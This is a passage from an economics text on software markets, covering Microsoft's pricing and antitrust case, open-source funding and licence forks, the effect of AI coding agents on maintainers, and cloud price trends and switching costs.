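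Spolsky suggested one reason why software was more likely than hardware to stay scarce. Small differences make it harder to switch programs, but not disk drives. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell, and the Dell would start normally. Yet he would not switch to a web browser he otherwise preferred, because it lacked a keyboard shortcut he was used to.

### What happened to software prices

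The quality-adjusted price of packaged software also fell, though more slowly than that of PCs. Gandal (1994), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets and an Empirical Test for Network Externalities*, found that spreadsheet prices, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by about 15% a year between 1986 and 1991. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, put the fall at 16% a year from 1987 to 1992. Sticker prices rose slightly over those years, so the entire measured fall came from better spreadsheets.

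*Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites* (White, Abel and colleagues, 2005) uses prices from retailers' advertisements in *PC World* magazine between 1984 and 2000. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 15% to 18% a year for operating systems and generally by 13% to 16% a year for office suites (bundles of a word processor, a spreadsheet and similar programs), with larger falls in the later years.

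If the price of an operating system falls 15% to 18% a year, it falls by a factor of between 11 and 20 over 15 years. The simplest desktop index fell by a factor of nearly 400 between 1984 and 1999. The gap is consistent with the scarce layer keeping more of its gains, but does not prove it, because chip makers also found ways to put more circuits on each chip every year and programmers had no equivalent.

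There are two reasons to be cautious about the retail study. Most people got their operating system installed on a new PC, at a price Microsoft had negotiated with the manufacturer, so magazine advertisements do not show what they paid. Microsoft also originally sponsored the research in connection with antitrust allegations, as White and colleagues disclose. In a separate study, Abel, Berndt and White (2003) used Microsoft's own sales records for 1993 to 2001 and found that the prices of its desktop programs fell by only a few per cent a year. They followed the same products over time, which misses much of the improvement when a new version replaces an old one. The true fall is probably between the two results.

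These studies also tried to measure what buyers would pay to use the same program as everyone else. Lotus 1-2-3 was the standard spreadsheet of the 1980s, and many offices had files and trained staff that depended on it. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that spreadsheets with Lotus menus cost 46% more than otherwise similar products, and that a 1% larger base of existing users was associated with a price about 0.75% higher. An earlier version of their paper (1993) put the premium for Lotus's own products at $272 on DOS, the operating system used on most PCs, but only $65 on other systems. *A hedonic study of network effects* reports a similar positive effect for word processors.

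A premium of this kind could reflect a real benefit, such as being able to exchange files with colleagues, or the cost of switching, which lets a supplier charge more without offering anything better. The price data cannot separate the two. Berndt and colleagues likewise argue that the estimated value of a PC feature is an outcome of the whole market, and measures neither what the feature is worth to buyers nor what it costs to make.

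### The dispute over Microsoft

By the mid-1990s Microsoft Word and Excel had displaced WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3 as the leading word processor and spreadsheet. *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1999) defended the result. It found that across many kinds of software, prices fell by more than half between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s where Microsoft competed, and by much less elsewhere. It also found that Microsoft's programs tended to take the lead in market share after magazine reviewers had judged them better. This is good evidence that switching costs did not protect an inferior product forever. The price comparison is weaker evidence, because Microsoft chose which markets to enter. If it favoured large and growing ones, prices there might have fallen quickly without it.

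*United States v. Microsoft*, which the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in 1998, was mainly about the operating system. Microsoft supplied more than 90% of the operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors. The trial judge found that a barrier protected this position because users wanted the system with the most programs, and developers wrote for the system with the most users. Netscape's web browser threatened the barrier because developers might one day write programs that ran in the browser on any operating system. Microsoft responded by giving away its own browser, restricting PC makers' freedom to promote Netscape's, and making deals with internet providers to favour its own.

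In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly. But the court overturned the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, sent a claim about bundling the browser with Windows back to the lower court, and cancelled an order to split the company in two. A settlement later required Microsoft to share technical information with rival developers and limited its power to punish PC makers. Microsoft remains a major supplier of business software.

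The falling prices are compatible with the court's finding. Applications and browsers are complements of Windows, so Microsoft had a reason to make them cheap even if it faced no competition in operating systems. A free browser saved users money but also weakened the company most likely to give them a choice of operating system. Low prices in the markets Microsoft entered are therefore poor evidence about whether it overcharged for Windows.

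The record of Microsoft's antitrust trial includes a November 1997 study in which the company considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98. Microsoft chose $89 instead, the price it estimated would bring in the most revenue. The judge saw no reason to think that $49 would have been unprofitable. Microsoft argued that a true monopolist would have charged much more for Windows. The appeals court was unpersuaded, since a monopolist may temporarily keep its price down to discourage rivals or to sell more of its other products.

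### How much users gained

A price index cannot measure consumer surplus by itself. If a $1,255 PC from 1999 would have cost half a million dollars in 1983, its buyer did not gain that much, because almost nobody would have bought it at that price. Greenwood and Kopecky, in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (2013), therefore modelled demand so that people buy no computers if the price is high enough. They estimated that PCs made American households better off by the equivalent of 2% to 3% of their spending. At spending levels around 2000, even the lower figure is more than $100 billion a year, several times what Microsoft and Intel earned worldwide.

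That estimate covers everything households gained from having PCs. Much of that gain came from progress in electronics, and some would have come even if IBM had kept the clones out. The estimate leaves out PCs bought by firms and any savings from them that the firms passed on to customers.

The suppliers' share is no easier to isolate. Part of Microsoft's $9.4 billion compensated it for the risk of developing products that might have failed, and prices in a competitive operating-system market would have had to cover that risk too. The gap between $49 and $89 gives some idea of the overcharge on a single upgrade, but $49 was the lower of two prices in an internal study, and a competitor might have charged less. The gap also excludes any loss from products that never appeared. If Netscape's browser had grown into an alternative to Windows, users might have gained better software as well as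 lower prices. The appeals court acknowledged that nobody could confidently reconstruct how the technology would have developed without Microsoft's conduct.

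## Open-source software: free code and who profited from it

Open-source software is close to the earlier example in which the computer and its operating system were both commodities, and sales could not cover the cost of writing the code. Its developers publish the source code (the text that programmers write) for anyone to use, change and pass on. Linux, a free operating system, runs most web servers, and it is the core of Android, which runs most phones. Users got the code for free, and most of the money went to companies that sold something alongside it.

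### How a licence takes the price to zero

A program's author owns the copyright and could charge for each copy, but an open-source licence gives everyone permission to copy it. If a company sells an open-source database for $50, any customer can legally give the same database away, so the price of a copy falls almost to zero. Rivals can use the program as it is, whereas Compaq had to write its own version of IBM's start-up code.

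Open-source licences set different conditions on reuse. Permissive licences, such as the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, let a company build the code into a product without publishing the product's own source. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the modified source on the same terms. But a company that only runs the modified program on its own servers is not distributing it, so it can keep its changes private. The Affero version (AGPL) requires such a company to offer the source to people who use the program over a network.

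Open-source software still needs maintainers, the people who fix bugs, review proposed changes and keep the program working as other software changes. Some are volunteers, but companies pay for much of the work. The 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey, cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly in staff time. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* counts about 1,500 member companies that support shared projects.

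It makes sense for a company to pay staff to write code that rivals can use when the code is expensive and doesn't affect which company customers choose. Suppose 20 banks need the same web server software, which costs $2 million a year to maintain. If the banks share the work, they each spend $100,000 a year instead of $2 million, which reduces their total spending from $40 million to $2 million, and none of them loses customers by sharing the software.

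Each bank would still prefer the other 19 to pay. But a bank that contributes nothing has to either wait for others to fix the bugs that affect it or fix them privately and reapply each fix every time the shared version changes. A fix it gives to the project becomes part of the next version. Contributing also teaches its programmers how the software works. Nagle's *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* (2018) argues that companies can become more productive by paying their own employees to contribute. Chip makers have another reason to work on Linux, because it complements their processors.

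These reasons are strongest for a large program that a company depends on every day, and much weaker for a small component that thousands of companies use without noticing.

### What free code is worth

The best-known valuation is *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024) goes through its argument step by step.

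1. **Finding the code.** The paper covers widely used open-source packages as they stood at the end of 2020. It draws on Census II, a study of the open-source components inside companies' software, and on BuiltWith, a service that records which technologies websites use.
2. **Writing it once.** A standard formula, COCOMO II, converts the size of each package into programmers' time. At average wages, rewriting everything once would cost $4.15 billion. The range is $1.22 billion to $6.22 billion, depending on which country's programmers do the work.
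3. **Writing it again at every firm.** The paper multiplies the cost of each package by the number of firms that use it. The total is $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.59 trillion to $13.18 trillion.
4. **Comparing that with actual spending.** Firms spent an estimated $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion.

The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one, so the average dollar of code is in use at about 2,100 firms. According to the abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes, firms would need to spend "3.5 times more" on software without open source. The last step supports a slightly different claim, that firms would spend 3.6 times as much as they do now ($12.2 trillion instead of $3.4 trillion), so the extra spending would be 2.6 times the current amount.

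Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, makes the more basic objection that if open-source software vanished, companies would write each package once and sell it, so firms would not all have to rewrite it. An appendix to the paper gives an estimate on this basis of only $177 million, which would raise software spending by about 0.005%. Whitacre thinks this should have been the main result. But the small figure is no more believable than the large one, because $177 million is less than a twentieth of what writing the code once would cost. Sellers who took in that much in total would lose nearly all their investment, and even if they took it in every year, they would need 23 years to recover it.

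Neither number measures consumer surplus. In the earlier example, a free program gives its 100 potential users a total surplus of $5,000. Suppose the program cost $1,000 to write. The table shows what would happen if the free version disappeared.

| What replaces the free program | Price | Cost or loss to users |
|---|---|---|
| Every user writes a new version | – | $100,000 |
| One supplier with no rivals | $50 | $3,750 |
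| One supplier that just covers its costs | $11.27 | $1,064 |

The first row uses the method behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, and its result is 20 times the program's total value to its users. None of them would pay $1,000 to replace something worth less than $100 to them. A user's loss can't exceed either the program's value to them or the cost of the cheapest replacement, so the $8.8 trillion is an upper limit, and probably a very high one. The $4.15 billion is closer to a lower limit, because users would at least have to cover the cost of writing the code once, as in the last row. That assumes all of the code is worth replacing, and it leaves out later maintenance.

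Replacement cost is also a misleading measure of software's value to users when AI makes programming cheaper. If the cost of writing code fell by 90%, the $8.8 trillion estimate would fall to $880 billion, although every program would be as useful as before.

Greenstein and Nagle (2014), in *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*, valued a single free program. Apache is a web server, which sends pages to visitors' browsers, and it grew out of a program written at the University of Illinois. Greenstein and Nagle took a 1% sample of the public web servers in use in the United States and valued the copies of Apache by comparing them with commercial software. They estimated that official statistics missed between $2 billion and $12 billion in value, equal to 1.3% to 8.7% of the country's stock of packaged software.

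This is a more realistic estimate of what users saved, since they could have bought another web server instead. It overstates the savings of anyone who would have gone without a website at that price, and it understates the total benefit because many firms would have paid more than the market price. A study for the European Commission took a third approach and estimated how much open source adds to the European Union's GDP. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business users, gives the study's result as €65 billion to €95 billion a year. Like other GDP figures, this leaves out what households gain from free programs.

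### Who made money from it

Red Hat sold subscriptions to a version of Linux that anyone could obtain free. Customers paid for testing, prompt security fixes, support, and assurance that the system would work with their hardware. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019. In its last full financial year before the purchase, Red Hat made a net profit of $434 million on sales of about $3.4 billion. That was 13% of sales, compared with 41% at Microsoft in 2000.

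Free copies limited what Red Hat could charge. The CentOS project rebuilt Red Hat's system from the published source, and firms that could manage without support used it for free. Red Hat later took over CentOS and, at the end of 2021, stopped maintaining the version that matched its own product. In 2023 it also stopped giving non-customers the exact source code. By then two new projects, Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux, had replaced CentOS, so users who had to move still had a free option.

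Cloud companies found a larger business in running open-source programs for their customers. A firm that needs a database can download one free, but has to install it, back it up and repair it at any hour. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, does this work and charges by the hour. The customer saves staff time and could still run the same code on a rented machine, which limits how much extra AWS can charge. The database's developers receive nothing unless AWS chooses to contribute.

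Device makers put Linux into routers, televisions and, through Google's Android, phones. *Digital Dark matter*, a set of slides on how national accounts miss free software, uses Android phones as an example of a paid product built from free inputs. Android also forced Microsoft to stop charging makers of phones and small tablets for Windows in 2014. Phone makers competed hard with one another, so buyers probably received much of the saving.

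Google made money from Android through advertising and its app store. In a 2016 court hearing, a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google, said Android had generated $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since 2008. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted the app store. Android was free, but Google's terms for the products around it restricted competition, much as Microsoft's had with Netscape.

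### Licence changes and forks

Several companies that had built open-source programs tried to stop cloud providers from selling them. The companies could not withdraw code they had already released, but they could put later versions under a stricter licence. Rivals could then take the last open version and develop it separately, which programmers call a fork.

| Program | Stricter licence | Main fork | What followed |
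|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | None of similar size | MongoDB kept the new licence |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021 | OpenSearch | Elastic added an open licence in 2024 |
| HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | August 2023 | OpenTofu | IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | Valkey | Redis added an open licence in 2025 |

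MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL), and Elastic and Redis later offered it too. Anyone who sells an SSPL program as a service must publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including the backup and management software. No large cloud provider would want to do that. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not recognise the SSPL as open source. HashiCorp chose the Business Source License, which bans competing products but turns each version into open source after four years. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) gives the companies' case that cloud providers were taking the profits without contributing in proportion.

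After these changes, firms could still run the software on their own machines for free. The changes mainly left users with fewer companies to choose from for hosting and related services. The effect on users depended on whether a good substitute appeared.

In January 2019 AWS launched DocumentDB, an imitation of MongoDB that accepted many of the same commands but ran on AWS's own code. It gave some customers another hosted option, although programs that relied on missing features would not work with it. MongoDB's annual sales grew from about $270 million to $2 billion in the six years after the licence change, mostly through its own hosting service, though they might also have grown under the old licence. The company was still making a loss, so users were not obviously paying too much.

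Switching was harder for Elasticsearch's users. AWS led the OpenSearch fork, which remained free, but from August 2021 the software Elastic supplied for connecting programs to Elasticsearch no longer worked with OpenSearch. A firm that moved to OpenSearch had to replace that software in its own programs, and the two products have since diverged further.

HashiCorp's licence change worried firms that could not tell whether HashiCorp would regard their products as competitors. Companies that sold services around Terraform backed OpenTofu, which had a usable version by January 2024. Their customers therefore did not have to move to HashiCorp's own service. OpenTofu also added encryption for the files that record a customer's set-up, which users had wanted for years.

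The clearest price evidence comes from Redis, which dropped its permissive licence after 15 years of contributions from more than 700 people (Willison, *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing*). An open-source fork, Valkey, began within days, and AWS now says more than 50 companies support it, including Google Cloud, Oracle and Ericsson. AWS priced hosted Valkey 20% below hosted Redis for customers who rent whole machines and 33% below for those who pay by use (*Announcing Amazon ElastiCache for Valkey*, 2024). It also cut the minimum size of a pay-by-use store from 1 gigabyte to 100 megabytes, so the cheapest option cost $6 a month. The 20% discount was still on AWS's price list in August 2026.

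A firm that spent $100,000 a year on hosted Redis machines could therefore save $20,000 by switching, less the cost of testing and moving. AWS was not saving a licence fee, because the Redis versions it hosted predated the licence change, and the first Valkey version it offered was almost the same code. The discount therefore suggests that AWS had been charging well above cost and gave up some of its markup to move customers to a program it could help control. Customers had not received that saving while Redis itself was free.

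Redis returned to open source in May 2025. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) explains that users can take version 8 under the AGPL or either of the two stricter licences. The return is only partial, because the AGPL does not let companies keep their changes secret, as the old BSD licence did. Redis's chief executive, Trollope, said the stricter licence had served its purpose, according to heise online's *Redis: another license turnaround*. LWN's report credits the change to the program's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who wanted his new code to be open source. Competition from Valkey may also have played a part.

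The right to fork limits how badly an owner can treat its users, because they will leave once staying is worse than switching. But a fork of a large program needs programmers. Companies with money at stake backed all three successful forks, and a neglected component that nobody sells may have no such backer.

### What happens when AI agents choose the code

The supply of open-source software depends on rewards that users often provide without meaning to. They read the documentation and discover a paid version, report bugs, or hire a programmer whose work they admire. Koren and colleagues examine what happens under "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it, choosing and combining open-source packages. The person then uses those packages without visiting their websites.

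In the model, developers invest in writing a project before they know how good it will be, and publish it only if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging and maintaining it. Users choose a package, then decide whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. If *v* is the share of use that goes through agents, the maintainer's reward per user falls to 1 − *v* times its previous level. AI also makes packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new software on existing packages.

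The table applies the paper's formulas and preferred values to two situations. In the first, AI helps developers but users still deal with projects directly. In the second, 70% of use goes through agents. Packages then become 49% more useful and the cost of development falls by 12%, but the reward per user falls by 70%.

| Change from a world without AI agents | Only developers use AI | Users also go through agents |
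|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

The result depends almost entirely on the maintainers' reward. If agents handled 70% of use and the reward per user stayed the same, users would gain 57% under the formulas instead of losing 36%.

Koren and colleagues calculate that at least 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on direct attention, such as grants and contracts with large companies, to keep as many projects going as before. But users can be better off with fewer projects if each is easier to use. In the same formulas, they break even when about 35% of the reward is independent of attention. The outlook for users is much less bleak than the paper's title suggests, though the 35% figure depends on how reliable the model is.

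Some of the model's values rest on weak evidence. The figure for how easily users can replace one package with another comes from video games. The figure for how readily they switch to AI comes from experiments with earlier coding assistants. The model also leaves out commercial software sold by subscription, and treats each package as the work of a single decision-maker.

There is good evidence that attention has fallen. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25% within six months. Learner (FT Weekend Magazine, 2026) reports that monthly questions on the site fell from more than 100,000 just before ChatGPT's launch to fewer than 1,500 in June 2026. Learner also describes experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads,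 but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

There is less evidence on income. The main case is Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, whose owner sells ready-made components to people who find them through the documentation. Its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80%, even though Tailwind was more popular than ever. Google, the web-hosting company Vercel and other firms then offered sponsorship.

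Tailwind was unusually exposed because it relied on its documentation to find customers. huizhou92's *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a reply on a developer's blog, disputes that projects depend on contact with their users in the way the model requires. The $7.7 billion a year from organisations supports that reply, since companies pay engineers to work on Linux whether or not anyone reads the documentation. But many small projects have no such backer, and their maintainers work for reputation or enjoyment. Learner quotes Koren asking why these maintainers should "write something that is only used by machines".

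The supply of new packages has not yet shrunk. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examined four registries, the sites from which programmers download packages. Growth in new packages slowed between December 2022 and January 2025 and then sped up once coding agents became available. This doesn't refute the model's long-run prediction, since a new package may have no users and its author may abandon it within months.

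### More contributions to check

AI also affects maintainers' workload. Writing a plausible bug report or code change used to take effort, which kept the number down. The program curl, which moves data across the internet, has more than 20 billion installations. In January 2026 its maintainers stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Fewer than one report in 20 was real, and they had to investigate them all. The same month Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, closed it to outside contributions.

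On average, the increase in proposed code changes has been modest. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 294 popular projects in 2025 with a forecast from the previous two years. Proposed changes were 6.8% above the forecast, or fewer than two extra a week for each project, and regular contributors submitted about 95% of the extra changes. The largest effect was on people who contributed only once, who had roughly 40% of their changes accepted instead of the expected half.

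The comparison has no control group, so it counts everything unusual about 2025 as an effect of AI. Bug reports and other requests fell by 8%, and a check on the method failed for those figures. The title describes an attack that overwhelms open source, which fits curl in 2025 better than the average project. Maintainers were also short of time long before AI, as *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) points out.

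The quality of AI-assisted bug reports has since improved. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. AI had a visible role in 0.7% of those filed in 2024 and 8.3% of those filed in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share they confirmed rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. At curl, the share of security reports that proved real recovered to about 16% by April 2026. By October, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

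This is better for users only if someone fixes the bugs. Stenberg told Learner that AI tools are much better at finding problems than at fixing them. Maintainers and contributors do use AI for some of the work. Nesbitt (2026) found that in 5,682 projects that much other software depends on, changes marked as AI-assisted or AI-written rose from 0.48% of all changes in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share is higher, because many people don't mark their use of AI. Liu and colleagues also found that maintainers rejected 24% of AI-written test cases meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5% of others, so people still have to spend time checking AI's work.

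Projects can protect maintainers' time by limiting contributions from outsiders. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source contributors, 73% said they would probably tighten automatic checks, and 71% would close suspicious submissions without reviewing them. Both measures take little effort, but they could turn away future maintainers, who usually start as outsiders and need a lot of help with their first changes.

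Koren and colleagues would rather raise maintainers' pay by having AI companies share subscription revenue with the projects their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. The agents' software already records which packages it loads, so the companies could tell which projects to pay. AI users would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. In the model, they would still be better off because the payments would keep useful packages available. But no single AI company has much reason to start, since its rivals' customers would benefit from the same packages without paying.

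## Cloud computing: price cuts, concentration and switching

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, began renting out computers in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed two years later. AWS's prices fell substantially between 2009 and 2016, especially after its rivals began to compete on price. List prices have changed much less since then, and the two largest providers have earned high returns.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, distinguish several layers of service. The lowest is infrastructure, such as disk space or a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one). The next is the platform, where the provider also runs the operating system or a database. Some services above that layer run a customer's code on demand and charge only while it is running. Infrastructure comes closest to a commodity, since a gigabyte of storage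 is much the same from any provider. Programs written for one provider's platform are harder to move to another.

### From a fixed cost to a usage charge

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets needs 100 servers on the ten busiest days of the year and five on every other day. If a server costs $3,000 and lasts four years, owning 100 of them costs $75,000 a year before electricity and staff. Renting servers at 20 cents an hour each costs about $13,300 a year, because the company pays for the extra 95 machines on only ten days. The provider can offer this because its customers are busy at different times, so one machine can serve several of them.

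A company that needed all 100 servers around the clock would pay $175,200 a year in rent, which might be more than the full cost of owning them.

When a software company rents computing instead of buying servers, part of its fixed cost becomes a marginal cost. In the circle model, each of ten firms had a fixed cost of $400,000 a year and charged a markup of $40. Suppose $100,000 of each firm's fixed cost was for servers, or $10 per customer, and that rented computing costs $3 per customer. The fixed cost falls to $300,000, which lets more firms enter and lowers the markup to $34.64. The markup falls by $5.36 and the marginal cost rises by $3, so the price falls by $2.36. The price would rise if renting cost more than $5.36 per customer, even if that was less than the $10 the servers had cost.

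### How far AWS's prices fell

Byrne and colleagues collected AWS's list prices from archived copies of its web pages. They had 4,079 prices for computing, 5,340 for databases and 445 for storage. Storage needed no adjustment for quality. For the other two, they compared each quarter with the next using a hedonic equation:

ln(price) = a + b₁ × feature₁ + b₂ × feature₂ + … + d × D

The features include memory and processor power, and D is 0 in the earlier quarter of each pair and 1 in the later one. The coefficient d measures how much prices changed between the two quarters for machines with the same features. In the first quarter of 2014, d for computing was −0.329, so prices fell 28%. Byrne and colleagues estimated the equation separately for each pair of quarters, which allowed the value of a feature to change over time. The simplest index for desktop PCs did not allow this.

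The table gives the falls implied by their indexes.

| | Computing | Databases | Storage (first terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter covered | Q1 2009 | Q2 2010 | Q1 2009 |
| Total fall to the end of 2013 | 22% | 13% | 43% |
| Total fall, end of 2013 to end of 2016 | 37% | 56% | 73% |
| Annual fall to the end of 2013 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Annual fall, end of 2013 to end of 2016 | 14.5% | 24.1% | 35.3% |

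Byrne and colleagues report lower average annual price declines for 2014 to 2016, at 10.5% for computing, 22.6% for databases and about 25% for storage across all customer sizes. Their computing average does not match the index printed in the same table, but prices fell faster after 2013 on either calculation.

Byrne and colleagues suspect that competition was part of the reason, because Microsoft began posting its cloud prices in early 2014. The order of events supports this. Google cut the price of its rented machines by about a third on 25 March 2014, AWS announced cuts the next day, and Microsoft followed within a week. Chips and disks had been getting cheaper for years, so a sudden fall in costs probably doesn't explain cuts this large within a week. As with its later discount on Valkey, AWS was probably giving up part of its markup.

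Small customers received the largest cuts in storage prices. The list price of the first terabyte fell by 65% in the first quarter of 2014, compared with 36% for storage beyond 5,000 terabytes. Most of the fall in computing prices came from better machines offered at roughly the old prices, so a customer who stayed on an old machine would have missed much of it.

The indexes cover only list prices for customers who make no commitment. Firms that reserve machines in advance pay less, and large users get discounts. If a firm moved from ordinary to reserved machines during these years, its costs would have fallen faster than the index. Byrne and colleagues also had no sales figures, so their indexes give a rarely rented machine the same weight as a popular one.

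### What prices have done since

US government statisticians applied a similar method to list prices at AWS, Microsoft and Google from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019. With features held constant, AWS's prices rose by about 4% over the two years. Microsoft's rose by between 3% and 8%, depending on how the statisticians measured the processor. None of the quarterly changes was statistically significant, but prices clearly did not fall as they had earlier.

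An index of this kind can miss some of the gain from new machines. In November 2017 AWS introduced a range of machines that it described as 14% faster than the previous one at the same price. A customer who switched could do the same work for about 12% less. The estimated fall in AWS's prices around that time was only 3%, partly because the index gave older machines, whose prices had not changed, as much weight as the new ones.

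The price of AWS's standard storage in Virginia fell from 15 cents per gigabyte a month in 2009 to 2.3 cents by the end of 2016. It was still 2.3 cents in 2025, although disks had become cheaper. Other cloud prices have both risen and fallen. Microsoft raised its cloud prices in pounds by 9% in April 2023 to align them with its dollar prices. AWS cut the price of some machines with AI chips by up to 45% in June 2025. In January 2026, with AI computing in heavy demand, it raised the price of short-term reservations for similar machines by about 15%.

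Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, also found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that prices had recently risen for some services and fallen for others. The rapid price falls of 2014 to 2016 therefore seem to have come from a short burst of competition.

### Which firms gained

Cheap rented computing should help new firms most, because they have little money and don't yet know how much computing they will need. Suppose an idea has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. If investors have to spend $1.5 million before finding out whether customers want the product, they will refuse, since the expected return is only $1 million. If they can test the idea on rented machines for $300,000, and spend the other $1.2 million only if the test succeeds, the expected cost falls to $420,000. The project is now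 worth funding, even though a successful company still costs $1.5 million to build.

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares start-ups in fields that AWS made cheaper to enter, such as consumer websites, with start-ups in other fields, before and after AWS opened. First investments in the affected fields shrank by about 20% relative to the others, but the companies that survived raised about as much in total as before. Investors also backed younger and less experienced founders, and gave up on more companies after the first round. Money shifted towards ideas that were quick and cheap to test, so complex technologies received a smaller share.

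*Economies Before Scale* (2017), by Jin and McElheran, studied firms' use of the cloud with US census data on manufacturing plants. Young plants that spent more on outside computing services were more productive and more likely to survive, while owning computer equipment brought them no similar advantage. Good management could explain part of this, since well-run plants may be quicker to try new services.

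DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2020) tried to deal with that problem in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*. Fibre broadband, which makes the cloud more practical, reached different parts of Britain at different times for reasons that had little to do with any single firm. They used these differences to estimate the effect of adopting the cloud, and found that young firms gained employees and sales. They assumed that fibre helped firms only through the cloud. But faster internet also makes it easier to sell online or hold video calls, so they may have credited the cloud with some of those benefits.

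None of this research measures what households gained. Byrne and colleagues point out that businesses buy most cloud services as an input, which makes the effects hard to find in official statistics. Economists do not appear to have estimated how much of the saving firms passed on to their customers.

The direct saving from cloud price cuts is probably small for each household. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2024. A 10% price cut would save them about £1 billion a year, or roughly £37 per household if businesses and public services passed on all of it. Households may have gained more from services that would not exist if their founders had needed to buy servers first, but nobody has measured that gain.

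### Why few customers switch

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It published market shares as ranges to protect commercial secrets.

| Share of the market in 2024 | Infrastructure | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Infrastructure was the more concentrated layer, even though it is the closest to a commodity. Byrne and colleagues had repeated a common prediction that infrastructure would become a commodity while value moved up to platforms and applications. A market for similar products can still have few sellers, because a new provider must pay for data centres, networks and servers, and could not recover most of that money if it failed. Larger providers also have lower average costs and a wider range of services.

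Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. That would be less worrying if providers competed hard for new customers, because lower list prices also benefit existing ones. Demand grew by nearly 30% a year between 2020 and 2024, so there was new business to compete for, and Microsoft took infrastructure share from AWS over this period. But providers negotiate discounts with individual customers, so a firm that cannot easily leave may get a worse deal than one that has yet to choose a provider.

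One obstacle to switching is the egress fee, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud, although moving data in is free. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives AWS's first paid rate as 9 cents per gigabyte in Virginia and 12 cents in Singapore. The Virginia rate has not changed since the end of 2014, while the price of storage and computing has fallen.

Taking a gigabyte out costs 9 cents, as much as storing it for almost four months. A firm with 100 terabytes of data would pay up to $9,000 to move it. If a rival's storage were 10% cheaper, the firm would save about $230 a month and need more than three years to recover the fee. In 2024 the large providers began waiving the fee for departing customers, under certain conditions. The fee still applied to firms that used two clouds at once and regularly moved data between them.

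Technical differences also make switching harder. A program that relies on one provider's database or security system may need rewriting before it can run elsewhere, and staff who know AWS well have to learn a new system. Discounts and free credits also tie customers to a provider. The CMA decided that discounts for committing to a level of spending did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. It also saw no present harm in the free credits that large providers give customers, although smaller providers struggle to match them.

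Microsoft has another advantage because many firms need its software, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database, whichever cloud they use. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for this software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. If Microsoft sells a licence to its own customer for £100 but charges AWS £120, for example, AWS has to be £20 cheaper on everything else to match Microsoft's total price. The CMA found that AWS and Google passed at least some of the extra cost on to their customers, and that Microsoft's pricing weakened its most important competitors.

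### Are the returns too high?

The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had for several years earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital". Returns that stay high for years suggest that something may be keeping new competitors out.

The CMA's *Appendix E* compares two percentages. The first is the return on capital employed:

return on capital employed = operating profit ÷ capital employed

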